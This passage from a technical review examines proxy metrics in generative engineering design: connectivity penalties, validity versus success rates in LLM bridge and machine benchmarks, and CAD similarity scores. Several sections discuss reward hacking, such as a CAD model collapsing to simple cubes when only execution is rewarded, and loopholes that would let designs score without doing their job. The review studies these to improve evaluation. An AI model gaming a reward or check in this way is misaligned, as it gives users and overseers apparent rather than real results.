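The formulas follow from multiplying the network's own probability for the next image by p(x) and by e^(−c(x)), which makes connected and stiff designs more likely. For a single pixel with variance σ², suppose the estimated compliance changes with slope g near μ. Leaving the classifier aside, the exponent of the new probability is

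−(x − μ)²/(2σ²) − gx = −(x − μ + σ²g)²/(2σ²) + constant

This is another normal distribution with the same variance, and its mean has moved from μ to μ − σ²g.

Both estimates are less reliable early in the process. The classifier was right 98.8% of the time on designs with up to 25% noise, but only 54.6% of the time above 75%. Mazé and Ahmed therefore apply each shift only after the noise has fallen below a chosen level.

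They also ran TopoDiff without either shift, on problems with supports like those in the training data and on problems with unfamiliar ones:

| Measure | Familiar, unguided | Familiar, guided | Unfamiliar, unguided | Unfamiliar, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designs with floating material | 6.64% | 5.54% | 7.53% | 6.21% |
| Average compliance error | 4.10% | 4.39% | 22.13% | 18.40% |
| Median compliance error | 0.80% | 0.83% | 1.88% | 1.82% |
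| Compliance error above 30% | 2.33% | 2.56% | 8.20% | 8.10% |

Guidance reduced the share of designs with floating material by about a sixth in both tests. With familiar supports, the change in average compliance error was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). With unfamiliar supports, the average error fell by 17% (p = 0.05 in a one-tailed test). The share of errors above 30% hardly changed, so the average fell mainly because the largest errors became smaller.

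Mazé and Ahmed switched both shifts on or off together, so the table does not give separate effects for the classifier and the regressor. Guidance accounts for little of TopoDiff's lead over the older TopologyGAN. With familiar supports, 46.8% of TopologyGAN's designs had floating material, compared with 6.6% of unguided TopoDiff's, and guidance lowered the rate by about one more percentage point. Better imitation had already prevented most of the disconnected structures, as it later did in OAT3D. Lu and Wei likewise eliminated isolated pieces in two test beams by changing the network's architecture and input features.

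A classifier for floating material also does not correct other defects, such as violated support conditions. In *Censored Sampling for Topology Design*, a human evaluator judged that 48.3% of TopoDiff's designs violated these conditions, for example by failing to touch a support. Guidance from a small network trained on human labels reduced this to 31.3%, and a second round of labelling reduced it to 28.7%. The share of designs with floating material rose slightly to 7.3% after the first round, then fell to 4.7% after the second. Some of the support violations may have been mechanically harmless, because the figures count visible defects and a stiff structure need not use every support.

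### Penalizing floating material during training

Lutheran and colleagues (2025) moved the pressure for connectivity from sampling to training. Their generator runs a diffusion model on compressed designs, and they trained the network that does the compressing to minimize

L = L_rec + β₁L_KL + β₂(VF + LD + FM)

L_rec is the reconstruction error, and L_KL keeps the compressed designs close to a standard normal distribution, so that similar numbers decode to similar shapes. The last three terms penalize the wrong volume fraction, missing material at the load, and floating material.

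Adding those three terms improved both connectivity and stiffness. The share of designs with floating material fell from 15.0% to 7.4%, and the share with compliance errors above 30% fell from 34.4% to 6.2%. But the average error in volume fraction also fell, from 14.8% to 2.2%, which may explain much of the gain in stiffness.

The floating-material term may have contributed little. It is the yes-or-no score based on component labelling, and a small change in density almost never changes the number of pieces, so the term's gradient, which training relies on, is zero almost everywhere. The tests of different weights fit this explanation. Raising β₂ from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced the volume error at all three values of β₁, but at one of them floating material rose from about 14% to 17%.

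A graded penalty avoids this problem, and Lutheran and colleagues used one in their 2026 transformer. *HPG-Diff* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also uses one. It simulates heat spreading from the loads through the design and penalizes floating material, which the heat does not reach.

A simplified strip of three elements shows why such a penalty can guide training. The first element is solid and carries the load, the second is a gap with density g, and the third is a detached piece with density s. If each element multiplies the heat it receives by its own density, the third ends up with heat gs. The unheated material is then

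s − gs = s(1 − g)

This quantity changes smoothly with both densities. Training can reduce it by raising g, which closes the gap, or by lowering s, which deletes the piece. At g = 0.1 and s = 1, the slopes are −1 in g and 0.9 in s, so the two changes are almost equally effective. If the detached piece is the far half of a broken strut, deleting it satisfies the penalty without restoring the strut, so some other part of the training has to favour the repair. If heat starts only at the loads, it also warms material that is not connected to a support.

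HPG-Diff combines the penalty with precomputed physical features that steer the removal of noise. On problems resembling its training data, its average compliance error was 0.87% and its floating-material ratio was 2.90%. On problems with unfamiliar conditions, the compliance error was six times as high, at 5.29%, while the ratio was slightly lower, at 2.44%. The drop in the ratio could be chance, but even a constant ratio would not have revealed the loss of stiffness. Guided TopoDiff shows much the same pattern. On unfamiliar supports, its average compliance error quadrupled, while floating material rose only from 5.5% to 6.2%.

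Models with similar rates of high compliance error can also differ widely in how often they produce floating material. In *Transformer-based Topology Optimization* (2025), two of the five model sizes had compliance errors above 30% in 5.0% and 5.2% of their designs, but floating material in 48.6% and 12.2%, respectively.

### Connectivity constraints in conventional optimization

Conventional optimizers can treat connectivity as a constraint on the final design. Cool and colleagues divide such constraints into geometric ones, which use only the shape, and physics-based ones. One kind of geometric constraint confines holes to the edge of the part, and another uses a flood fill to find enclosed holes. The spectral graph method links neighbouring elements with weights that depend on their densities and represents the links as a matrix, the graph Laplacian, which has one zero eigenvalue for each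 separate piece.

Physics-based constraints require solving an additional physical problem. The virtual-temperature method checks for trapped heat. A vibration constraint keeps the structure's lowest natural frequencies above a limit, which rules out loose pieces because they can drift without resistance and so have a natural frequency of zero. A limit on compliance under a fixed load guarantees a path from that load to the supports but permits loose pieces elsewhere. A limit on compliance under the structure's own weight rules out those pieces too, because the weight of each piece has to be supported. For materials with a repeating pattern, engineers can require a minimum average stiffness or conductivity, but this does not guarantee full connection.

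A connectivity constraint can also save computing time. *Investigating the Interplay of Parameterization and Optimizer in Gradient-Free Topology Optimization* (2026) measures the shortest distance needed to join all the parts of a design and uses it to avoid unnecessary simulations, while the optimizer's objective is still to minimize compliance.

Cool and colleagues tested five constraints on a problem that rewards weak connections. They optimized the core between two plates to block sound from 2,500 to 3,000 hertz. Without a constraint, the optimizer separated the plates completely and reached a sound reduction of 135 decibels, but the panel had practically no vertical stiffness. The following designs satisfied different constraints and blocked sound about equally well. The last column compares their compliance with that of a panel whose core is completely solid:

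| Constraint | Sound reduction (decibels) | Compliance, as a multiple of the solid panel's |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance under a fixed load | 84.6 | 15 |
| Vibration frequency | 85.3 | 20 |
| Compliance under own weight | 83.5 | 36 |
| Virtual temperature | 85.2 | 65 |
| Spectral graph | 84.5 | 71 |

The fixed-load constraint does well in the last column because it limits the quantity measured there. The virtual-temperature design was more than four times as flexible, even though its plates were connected. Cool and colleagues observed that the virtual-temperature constraint favours features of the minimum permitted width, which conduct heat well. Splitting a straight strip into four strips, each a quarter of the width, leaves the total conduction unchanged. But bending stiffness is proportional to the cube of the width, so the four strips together have only 4 × (1/4)³, or one sixteenth, of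 the original stiffness.

The own-weight constraint also led to slender links. When it was strictest, the optimizer put most of the material near the fixed bottom plate and held up the top plate with a thin connection. These links carried load, and a minimum feature size applied in every case. The review also describes a more serious defect from the design of flexible mechanisms, where optimizers produced single-node hinges. Engineers sometimes added a stiffness requirement to prevent them.

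Tightening the temperature constraint did not reliably make the panel stiffer. As the permitted temperature fell from 2.75 to 2.25 and then 1.75 times that of the solid panel, the relative compliance fell from 193 to 65, then rose to 123. Each result was the best of six random starts, and such searches often settle on different local optima, so the rise may not be a general effect. Virtual heat had little advantage in computing time, because checking compliance under a fixed load took about as long.

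### Does targeting connectivity make stiffness worse?

To test directly for a Goodhart effect, researchers could train the same generator several times on the same data, raising only the weight of the floating-material penalty from zero. They would hold the volume fraction constant and measure compliance on every design, including the failures that some averages omit. The results would indicate a Goodhart effect if floating material became rarer while stiffness stayed the same or fell, and if designs without floating material became more likely to be too flexible.

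Mazé and Ahmed's work on TopoDiff comes closest to testing whether reducing floating material also reduces compliance errors, although they also changed how strongly the generator was steered toward low compliance. With supports not seen in training, guidance reduced both the share of designs with floating material and the share with large compliance errors. With supports seen in training, it cut the first share by 1.1 percentage points, but the second rose from 2.33% to 2.56%. If the removed pieces had marked broken load paths, the share with large errors should have fallen, so most of the pieces were probably harmless specks.

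In the 2025 experiment by Lutheran and colleagues, connectivity and stiffness improved together, and volume probably contributed. Changing the autoencoder reduced floating material but made large compliance errors more common. This result is not evidence of a Goodhart effect, because neither version included a connectivity penalty.

The sound-blocking panel is the case that best fits Goodhart's law, because its optimizer benefited from making the connection as weak as the constraint allowed. Even so, the panel was stiffer under every constraint than it was with no connection. Tightening the constraint further may do harm, since the stricter temperature limit nearly doubled the compliance.

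## Validity and success rates in bridge and machine design benchmarks

Benchmarks in which language models design bridges and machines usually include connectivity among several formal rules. The validity rate is the share of designs that pass all of these rules before any physical test. The success rate is the share of attempts that meet the benchmark's pass criterion, which varies widely in strictness. Depending on the benchmark, a design may count as successful if software can read it, if it obeys the building rules, if it survives a simulation, or only if it does its job.

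Designs can pass a simulator's validity checks far more often than they complete their tasks. In *Bridging Language and Physics*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to design soft robots whose flexible bodies bend when motors pull on tendons. Software loaded each design into a simulator, ran its motors and checked for faults such as self-collision, and 96.2% of the designs passed. After a standard round of reinforcement learning to control the robots, an average of 26.7% completed their tasks. Every robot received the same basic training, so some of the failures may be due to the controller rather than the body. The researchers also built three of the robots, which completed their tasks in the real world.

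### How PolyBridgeBench tests a bridge

*PolyBridgeBench* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) provides the clearest comparison of validity with function. It tested six models that accept images as well as text on 189 levels of Poly Bridge, a two-dimensional bridge-building game. In 149 levels, the span, the height of the banks, the anchor points or the load varies. The other 40 combine several difficulties, such as a heavy vehicle and a rock that the bridge must avoid. The model receives a picture of the scene, the coordinates of the anchors, the permitted materials, the vehicles and a budget, and returns a complete list of joints and members. Any design that works counts as a success, whether or not it resembles a human one.

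A program called the validator first checks that:

- the output parses and contains complete lists of joints and members;
- the original anchors are present and unmoved, and no new joint is fixed in space;
- every member runs between existing joints, uses a permitted material and respects its length limit (2 m for road and wood, 4 m for steel);
- no member is a duplicate, and every new joint has at least one member;
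- every connected group of new joints includes at least one anchor;
- no joint or member enters a forbidden zone;
- the total cost is within the budget.

The connection rule requires only one anchor, so it does not ensure that the bridge links the two banks. A single 2 m piece of road attached to the left bank would pass every check, though the paper reports no such design. A design that reaches the other bank may still fold, since connection does not make a truss rigid. Zhao and colleagues state that the validator defines what a model may build and does not predict stability.

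Each valid design runs in the game for 12 seconds. It succeeds only if all the vehicles reach their targets, which the software detects from the colour of one pixel in the final screenshot. A bridge that holds but takes too long to cross therefore fails. The criterion includes no safety margin, so a bridge that collapsed just behind the last vehicle would presumably pass, though the paper does not describe such a case.

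Requiring the vehicle to cross is stricter than requiring only that the bridge stand. On one level with a heavy vehicle, a bridge designed by Claude-Sonnet-5 would have passed a test of survival alone because it stayed intact for the full 12 seconds, but the vehicle remained near the left bank.

Another level shows how little the validator's result depends on strength. Two vehicles had to cross a 14 m span. Claude-Sonnet-5's first design had 10 road segments supported by 21 wooden and 6 steel members, and it failed near the right-hand side. The second design replaced six of the wooden members with steel and failed in much the same way. The third replaced the remaining 15 with steel, and both vehicles crossed. All three designs were valid and had the same joints and connections.

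### Valid@k, Success@k and Recovery@k

Each model gets up to three calls per level. After an invalid design, it receives the validator's error messages. After a failed run, it receives four frames from the simulation. To score these attempts, let vᵢₜ be 1 if call t on level i produces a valid design, and yᵢₜ be 1 if that design succeeds in simulation and 0 if it runs and fails. With N levels,

Valid@k = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[vᵢₜ = 1 for some t ≤ k]

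Success@k = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[yᵢₜ = 1 for some t ≤ k]

where 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Both measures divide by all 189 levels, so a level without a single valid design counts as a failure in Success@k.

Recovery@k measures repair after a failed simulation:

Recovery@k = (1/|Rₖ|) Σ 1[yᵢᵣ = 0 and yᵢₛ = 1 for some r < s ≤ k], summed over the levels i in Rₖ

Rₖ is the set of levels on which a run failed while the model still had a call and a simulation left. Two failed runs followed by a success count as one recovery. If the validator rejects a design and a later one works, the success counts toward Success@3 but not as a recovery.

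Recovery@k is hard to compare across models because its denominator depends on the model. With a loose budget, the denominator was 148 levels for Qwen3-VL-Plus and 25 for Kimi-K2.5. Claude-Sonnet-5 recovered on 31 of 62 levels and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview on 10 of 30, yet Gemini solved slightly more levels overall because more of its first designs worked.

### How the budget changes the ranking

Zhao and colleagues ran the whole benchmark under two budgets. For the strict one, they built a working bridge by hand on each level and set a limit based on it, between $6,500 and $42,000 in game money. The loose budget was $50,000 everywhere. These are the percentages after three calls:

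| Model | Valid@3, loose | Success@3, loose | Valid@3, strict | Success@3, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 96.3 | 84.7 | 37.0 | 24.9 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 97.9 | 81.5 | 88.4 | 50.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 79.9 | 46.0 | 49.7 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 33.9 | 40.7 | 7.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 41.8 | 18.5 | 29.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 92.1 | 12.2 | 61.4 | 1.6 |

Under the strict budget, Claude-Sonnet-5 moves ahead of Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, and the order of the other four models stays the same. Their successful bridges cost about the same under the loose budget, averaging $16,900 for Claude and $16,500 for Gemini, but Claude adapted better to the strict one. Claude's first design was valid on 94.7% of levels with the loose budget and 85.2% with the strict one, while Gemini's rate fell from 84.7% to 11.9%. Under the strict budget, 93.5% of Gemini's recorded errors were for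 members that were too long or designs that were too expensive.

Qwen3-VL-Plus ranked second of the six models on strict validity rate but last on success. Gemini ranked fifth on strict validity rate but second on success. The mismatch was greatest on the 40 levels that combine several difficulties. Qwen produced a valid design within the strict budget on 34 of them, but none of its designs successfully carried the vehicle.

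Stronger models than these six were available by December 2026, so the gap between validity and success may have changed. Each model attempted each level only once under each budget, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

### Does repairing designs for the validator make them worse?

The retry loop puts some optimization pressure on validity, because the model revises its design in response to the validator's messages. With the loose budget, Qwen3-VL-Plus's validity (the proxy) rose from 50.8% after one call to 92.1% after three, while its success (the objective, here a crossing in the game) rose from 2.6% to 12.2%. Success@k can never fall as k grows, because a level counts as solved once any call succeeds, so these two rates alone cannot rule out a Goodhart effect.

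A better comparison looks at the first simulated run on each level. If revising a design to satisfy the validator weakens the link between validity and function, designs that became valid only after a rejection should fail more often than designs that were valid at once. The published counts are sufficient to work this out. Any success that came neither on the first call nor after a failed run must be the first run of a design that followed a rejection. Qwen solved 23 levels with the loose budget, 5 of them on the first call and 16 after a failed run, which leaves 2. The same subtraction for every model gives:

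| Model | First run worked, design valid on first call | First run worked, design valid only after a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 136 of 160 (85%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 118 of 179 (66%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 34 of 59 (58%) | 28 of 92 (30%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 of 20 (55%) | 46 of 105 (44%) |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 11 of 23 (48%) | 17 of 56 (30%) |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 5 of 96 (5%) | 2 of 78 (3%) |

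Designs that followed a rejection did worse for five of the six models, and the result for the sixth is based on only six levels. A Goodhart effect would produce this pattern, but so would differences between the levels. A long span with a rock in the middle makes it harder both to follow the design rules and to build a bridge that works. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need many first attempts on each level so that they could compare revised and unrevised valid designs for the same gap.

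The table also shows that the validator was useful. Of the 64 levels GPT-5.2 solved, 46 were solved on the first run of a design that followed a rejection. Its rejected designs often had members that were too long, which the error message identifies exactly. Qwen gained little from such messages, since 16 of its 18 additional successes came after it had received frames from a failed run.

### Valid machines that do nothing

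A design in a bridge level either gets the vehicles across or fails, but machines can be given a graded score, so evaluators must also decide whether to report the average or the best. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BesiegeField, a test environment based on the machine-building game Besiege. A language model writes a program that adds parts such as wheels, hinges, springs and wooden blocks one at a time, specifying which face of an existing part each new one attaches to. The benchmark has seven kinds of task, and the most detailed results are for driving along a track and throwing a boulder.

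The environment measures validity in stages. Parse validity is the share of outputs that software can read as a complete program. Spatial validity is the share of those readable programs whose parts fit together without severe overlaps. Machine validity is the share of all outputs that meet both conditions. In one throwing test, 3 of 8 programs from OpenAI's o3 parsed and all 3 were spatially valid. Spatial validity was therefore 100% (3 of 3) and machine validity was 37.5% (3 of 8), although none of the three valid programs scored anything.

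High machine validity did not ensure high scores either. DeepSeek-V3 produced 7 valid throwing machines out of 8, but all scored zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 5 with an average score of 8.49. After DeepSeek's machines were revised using simulator feedback, the number of valid ones fell to 4 and their average score rose to 4.82. Zhang and colleagues also included a program that assembles parts at random while obeying the attachment rules, so all 8 of its machines were valid. Their average throwing score was 0.90, compared with 0.25 for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which also produced 8 valid machines, without access to images. On the driving task, Codex again produced 8 valid machines, but they averaged 43.3, compared with 5.2 for the random program.

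### Average and best machines after reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, on the simulated scores. They first fine-tuned it on 9,982 valid machines from Gemini 2.5 Pro, then applied reinforcement learning with the reward

R = (1 if the machine is valid, otherwise 0) × performance

A valid machine that does nothing earns no reward, so the model could not profit from validity alone. They generated 50 machines per task from the original model and from the trained one:

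| Task and measure | Original model | After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: valid machines | 46 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Driving: average score | 4.97 | 5.05 |
| Driving: best score | 19.10 | 45.72 |
| Throwing: valid machines | 11 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Throwing: average score | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Throwing: best score | 2.41 | 7.14 |

The best scores more than doubled after training, but each came from a single machine, and the typical machine did no better. In the throwing task, the best machine's score of 7.14, divided across 50 machines, adds 0.14 to the average, nearly all of the average after training. In the driving task, without the best machine in each sample, the average fell from 4.7 before training to 4.2 after.

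The best score is still a sensible measure for best-of-N sampling, where only the top candidate matters, but a maximum over 50 machines is a poor guide to what a user will get from one request. The best throwing score also rose during training, which gives some further support.

Training also made the machines more alike. In a training run on the throwing task that started from the original model, Zhang and colleagues measured how many changes it takes to turn one catapult's parts list into another's. The average fell from 10.9 after 40 training steps to 2.4 after 400. Among catapults built by human players, it was 15.7. They found that the model mostly refined the position and orientation of parts in a mechanism it already used. If that mechanism has a weakness the score does not reflect, most of the candidates will share it.

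### Loopholes in the machine scores

A machine could exploit the throwing task by carrying the boulder forward or letting it roll. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues put a wall around the building area and, in reinforcement learning, gave no reward unless the boulder rose above 3 m. In that training, they measured performance as the boulder's maximum height multiplied by its maximum distance.

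Rewarding the product of distance and height slightly changes the goal. For a boulder that leaves the ground at speed v and angle θ, without air resistance, the distance is v² sin 2θ / g and the height is v² sin²θ / (2g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Their product is proportional to sin³θ cos θ, which is largest at 60 degrees, whereas distance alone is largest at 45. At the same speed, a throw at 60 degrees gets 30% more reward than one at 45 but travels 13% less far. The paper does not report that machines drifted towards steep throws, and the effect would hardly matter yet because most of them failed to throw at all.

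In the driving task, performance is the distance covered by the machine's first block, so a machine could fall apart and still score well if that block kept moving. Zhang and colleagues do not report this happening either. They did observe odd-looking machines that scored well by exploiting the simulation's dynamics, and convincing-looking machines that failed. These cases are evidence against judging machines by appearance. They are not clear examples of reward hacking, because an ugly catapult that throws far has still served its stated purpose.

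### Success rates and indicators in BuildArena

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BuildArena*, also used Besiege, but with only six kinds of part and a different way of building. A group of agents that all run on the same language model plans the structure and adds one part at a time, while software checks each step and refuses any that would cause an overlap. Xia and colleagues ran this process 64 times for each model and task. They report a success rate, based on a minimum threshold, and a performance indicator, averaged over all 64 runs. GPT-5 had the highest success rate on eight of the nine tasks:

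| Task | Indicator | GPT-5 success: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport: build a vehicle | Maximum displacement | 78.1% | 23.4% | 26.6% |
| Support: build a bridge | Maximum load | 85.9% | 59.4% | 10.9% |
| Lift: build a rocket engine (easy) or a rocket | Thrust-to-weight ratio (easy) or maximum height | 95.3% | 10.9% | 17.2% |

A low rejection rate for steps did not reliably lead to good bridges. With the model Seed-1.6 on the easy bridge task, the full group of agents had 1.4% of its steps rejected and succeeded in 45.3% of runs. A reduced group of two agents had a similar rejection rate, 1.7%, but succeeded in only 4.7% of runs. A single agent had 44.7% of its steps rejected and succeeded in 22.6% of runs. Rejected steps take time, but the software keeps them out of the finished bridge.

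The success rate and the indicator can also rank models differently. On the easy transport task, Claude-4 succeeded in 17.2% of runs and GPT-5 in 78.1%, yet Claude-4 had the higher average displacement, 34.9 units against 30.7. A few vehicles that travel very far can raise one model's average above that of a model that succeeds more often.

When Xia and colleagues also gave GPT-5 a description of a strong bridge as an example on the easy bridge task, its success rate fell from 85.9% to 65.6% and its average load from 325 to 294. The average apparently counts failed bridges as zero, since models with no successes on bridge tasks have an average load of zero. If so, dividing the average load by the success rate gives the average load per successful bridge, which rose from about 378 without the example to 448 with it, an increase that neither published figure shows.

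### What could pass in BuildArena without doing the job

The prompt for the easy transport task asks for a vehicle that drives to a point 10 units east and 10 units north, about 14 units away. The indicator is maximum displacement, so a vehicle that drives past the target scores higher than one that stops there. Claude-4's vehicles averaged 34.9 units, so some of them went well beyond 14 units. On the hard level, the vehicle must also bring its cargo back, which maximum displacement does not measure.

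For the easy lift task, Xia and colleagues calculate the thrust-to-weight ratio from which water cannons are hot, rather than from a flight. A water cannon in Besiege has a mass of 1.5 and pushes with a force of 1.6, and heating it with a torch multiplies the force by 8.6. A machine with one cannon, a torch of mass 1 and a starting block of mass 0.25 has a ratio of 0.58 when the cannon is cold and 5.0 when it is hot, so success depends largely on placing the torch correctly. If the calculation ignores direction, two hot cannons pointing in opposite directions would pass despite producing no net thrust. In the harder versions the rocket has to fly, but its height is measured at its highest block, so a rocket that broke up and threw one part high could pass. The paper doesn't report either of these happening. GPT-5's drop from 95.3% for an engine to 10.9% for a rocket suggests that a good ratio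 is weak evidence of flight, although the two tasks differ in other ways.

In the bridge tasks, the gap is 5, 10 or 20 units wide and always 5 units deep. A design can avoid much of the difficulty of a wide span by standing on the floor of the gap. The example bridge that Xia and colleagues gave to GPT-5 has two pillars, each five one-unit blocks tall, just enough to reach the floor. Bridges on piers are ordinary engineering, so this is a legitimate answer to the prompt, but it makes the width of the gap a weaker measure of the task's difficulty. Xia and colleagues also saw models add wheels to bridges because wheels in Besiege brake automatically and would hold the structure in place. They regard this as creative. It serves the purpose within the game, though it relies on how the game implements wheels.

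Feedback about the load itself worked well on easy bridges. Xia and colleagues took 18 failed designs by Seed-1.6 and gave the model the simulation results after each round. In the second round 72% passed, and by the fifth all passed. On the medium rocket task, by contrast, DeepSeek-3.1's success rates over five rounds were 0%, 0%, 1.6%, 3.1% and 0%. These rates are for individual rounds, so unlike Success@k they can show a decline.

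### Game physics as a proxy

A successful crossing or flight in a game is, like other simulated results, a proxy for a working design. Zhao and colleagues state that Poly Bridge leaves out safety factors, the order of construction and many of the ways real bridges fail. Zhang and colleagues state that BesiegeField omits material properties, manufacturing tolerances and cost, among other things. Engineering simulators also have errors, but their developers aim to predict how real structures behave, whereas game developers have to make a game playable.

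Xia and colleagues checked their building software by reconstructing a 49-block machine by hand in Besiege and comparing it with the version the software had computed. No block differed in position by more than about 1.4 millionths of a unit. This verifies that the two programs position parts in the same way. To validate the physics, someone would have to physically build some of these machines and bridges and load them.

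## Executable programs and similarity to a reference shape

Unlike a bridge level in a game, most collections of CAD models do not come with a goal that software can test. As Berger and colleagues point out, they contain shapes without the loads those shapes have to carry. Researchers who build text-to-CAD systems, which turn a written description into a solid model, therefore usually measure whether the generated program runs and how closely its output resembles a reference shape.

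### Invalidity ratio, overlap and Chamfer distance

The invalidity ratio is the share of programs that do not produce a valid solid:

IR = invalid outputs / all outputs

*Text2CAD-Bench* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts an output as invalid if the code crashes, runs for more than 60 seconds, or produces an empty or degenerate shape. If 6 of 200 programs crash and 4 others return nothing, the invalidity ratio is 5%. Papers differ in which outputs they include in the total.

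Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much two solids A and B overlap:

IoU = volume of (A ∩ B) / volume of (A ∪ B)

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for solids that coincide exactly. Two 10 mm cubes, one of them shifted sideways by 1 mm, share 900 cubic millimetres and together fill 1,100, so their IoU is 0.82.

Chamfer distance compares surfaces. The software scatters points over each surface, which gives two sets P and Q, and measures how far each point is from the nearest point of the other set:

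CD = (1/|P|) Σ d(p, Q) + (1/|Q|) Σ d(q, P)

Suppose P has points at 0 and 10 mm along a line, and Q has points at 0, 10 and 13 mm. Every point of P coincides with a point of Q, so the first term is 0. The extra point of Q is 3 mm from the nearest point of P, so the second term, averaged over Q's three points, is 3/3 and the Chamfer distance is 1 mm. Some papers square the distances. Papers also scale the shapes to different sizes and sample from 8,192 to 100,000 points, so *CAD-WAM* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) warns against comparing published scores directly.

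Li and colleagues used the same procedure to re-score most of the systems they compared, on 7,962 descriptions of fairly simple parts. GPT-6 Astra failed to produce a valid solid for 2 of the descriptions and had an average IoU of 0.931. Claude Opus 5.5 failed on 9.1% and averaged 0.891, while their small specialized model failed on 0.7% and averaged 0.964.

A model with a low invalidity ratio can still produce shapes that match the reference poorly. The most difficult shapes in the tests by Wang and colleagues require operations such as sweeping a profile along a curve. Given plain geometric descriptions of these shapes, a specialized model called Text2CAD produced invalid output only 2% of the time, but its average IoU was 0.04. GPT-5.2 failed on 68%, and its valid outputs averaged 0.23. Nobody had rewarded Text2CAD for validity in particular, so the invalidity ratio was an incomplete measure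 from the start.

### A bracket in two pieces with an IoU of 0.999

Similarity scores can also miss fatal defects. The reference in this example is the 20 mm thick version of the aluminium arm from the first section. It is 120 mm long and 60 mm wide, with an 8 mm through-hole near the free end, where a bolt attaches the load. The table compares four candidates with it. As is common, the scoring first scales every shape so that its longest side is 1, and multiplies the Chamfer distance by 1,000.

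| Candidate | IoU | Chamfer distance | Result under load |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bolt hole | 0.993 | 1.0 | Nothing to attach the load to |
| Crack 0.1 mm wide right through the middle | 0.999 | 3.6 | Falls into two pieces |
| Half the size in every direction | 1.000 | 0 | Breaks |
| 24 mm thick instead of 20 mm | 0.83 | 21 | Works, and is stiffer than the reference |

These are exact geometric values. Wang and colleagues instead sample 30,000 random points on each surface, so even a perfect copy would have a Chamfer distance of about 7, because the two sets of points never coincide. The missing hole would add about 1. The best average in their main results, on the easiest shapes, was 44. They compute IoU on a grid with 256 cells along each side. For this arm, a cell would be about 0.47 mm wide, so the crack would usually fall between cell centres and be missed.

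The half-size arm gets a perfect score because the scaling removes the difference in size. Under the 2,000 newton load, its highest stress would be four times that of a full-size arm of the same shape. Halving the 20 mm arm would raise the stress from 60 megapascals to about 240, which the hardened alloy might just withstand. Halving the 12 mm version would raise it to about 670, more than twice the alloy's strength.

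At the specification's larger load of 3,000 newtons, the stress in the half-size copy of the 20 mm arm would reach about 360 megapascals, above the roughly 310 megapascals at which the alloy fails.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DrawScore*, explain why small features have so little effect on IoU and Chamfer distance. Halving the size of a hole that ends inside the part divides its effect on IoU by eight, because volume shrinks with the cube of size. Its effect on Chamfer distance also falls to an eighth, because the error covers a quarter of the area and is half as large. Their alternative projects both parts into three engineering drawings and compares the lines, so halving a feature's size only halves its effect. They applied IoU and the drawing comparison to 1,188 valid outputs from CAD agents. Of the 1,007 outputs with an IoU of at least 0.95, 18.9% scored below 0.95 on the drawings,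 and the lowest scored 0.42. Only 1.2% of the outputs that scored at least 0.95 on the drawings had an IoU below 0.95.

*ASSEMCAD* (Dong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) proves that Chamfer distance can rank an incomplete assembly above a complete one. Suppose a housing has 9,900 sample points and a pin 10 mm away has 100. In the paper's calculation, which squares the distances, leaving out the pin increases the Chamfer distance less than shifting the housing by 0.8 mm does. A real housing might have to shift further to outweigh the missing pin, because a flat face that slides along its own plane stays close to the reference surface, but parts with more surface area would still count for more.

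Counting holes and pieces can catch some of these errors with little computation. Li and colleagues compare the Euler characteristic of the two shapes, which for closed surfaces is twice the number of separate surfaces minus twice the number of through-holes. It is 0 for the reference arm and 2 for both the arm without a hole and the cracked arm, so the comparison detects both errors but would miss a hole in the wrong place.

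### Rewarding programs that run

In *ConCAD*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train a model to turn a picture of a part into a CadQuery program. They warn that rewarding execution alone easily leads to reward hacking, in which the model defaults to simple shapes such as a cube. A short program for a cube practically always runs, so its average reward is about 1, whereas attempts at an accurate program for a complicated part would average 0.7 if seven in ten ran.

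Their own reward combines three terms:

R = 0.1 R_exec + 0.3 R_con + 1.0 R_iou

R_exec is 1 if the program runs and produces a solid with positive volume, and 0 otherwise. R_con is the share of the reference program's design relations, such as mirrored features and proportions, that a text search finds in the generated program. R_iou is the IoU of the two solids after the software has aligned and rescaled them, or 0 if the program fails.

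Under this reward, a cube substituted for the 20 mm arm has an IoU of about 0.18 and earns 0.28 if it matches none of the relations. If the accurate program matches 80% of the relations and its shape has an IoU of 0.9, it earns 1.24 when it runs and 0.24 when it crashes, or 0.94 on average. The reward for relations also helps the model learn from failed programs, which would otherwise all earn nothing.

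Zhai and colleagues claim that rewarding execution alone leads to collapse toward a cube, but none of their training runs measures this. The closest run rewarded execution and design relations but not overlap. Average IoU fell from 0.717 to 0.654, while the invalidity ratio stayed at 1%. With all three rewards, IoU rose to 0.734 and the invalidity ratio fell to 0%. On a harder dataset, the full reward raised IoU from 0.443 to 0.507 but left the invalidity ratio at 23%, so the gain came from better shapes.

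The *DrawScore* experiments include the missing test. Chen and colleagues took a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, that had already learned from example programs, and trained it for 200 steps with a reward of 1 for a valid solid and 0 for anything else. They then tested it on 153 new parts:

| Measure | Before | After training on validity alone |
|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs | 75.2% | 86.9% |
| IoU | 0.338 | 0.358 |
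| Surface F-score | 0.307 | 0.191 |
| DrawScore | 0.242 | 0.199 |

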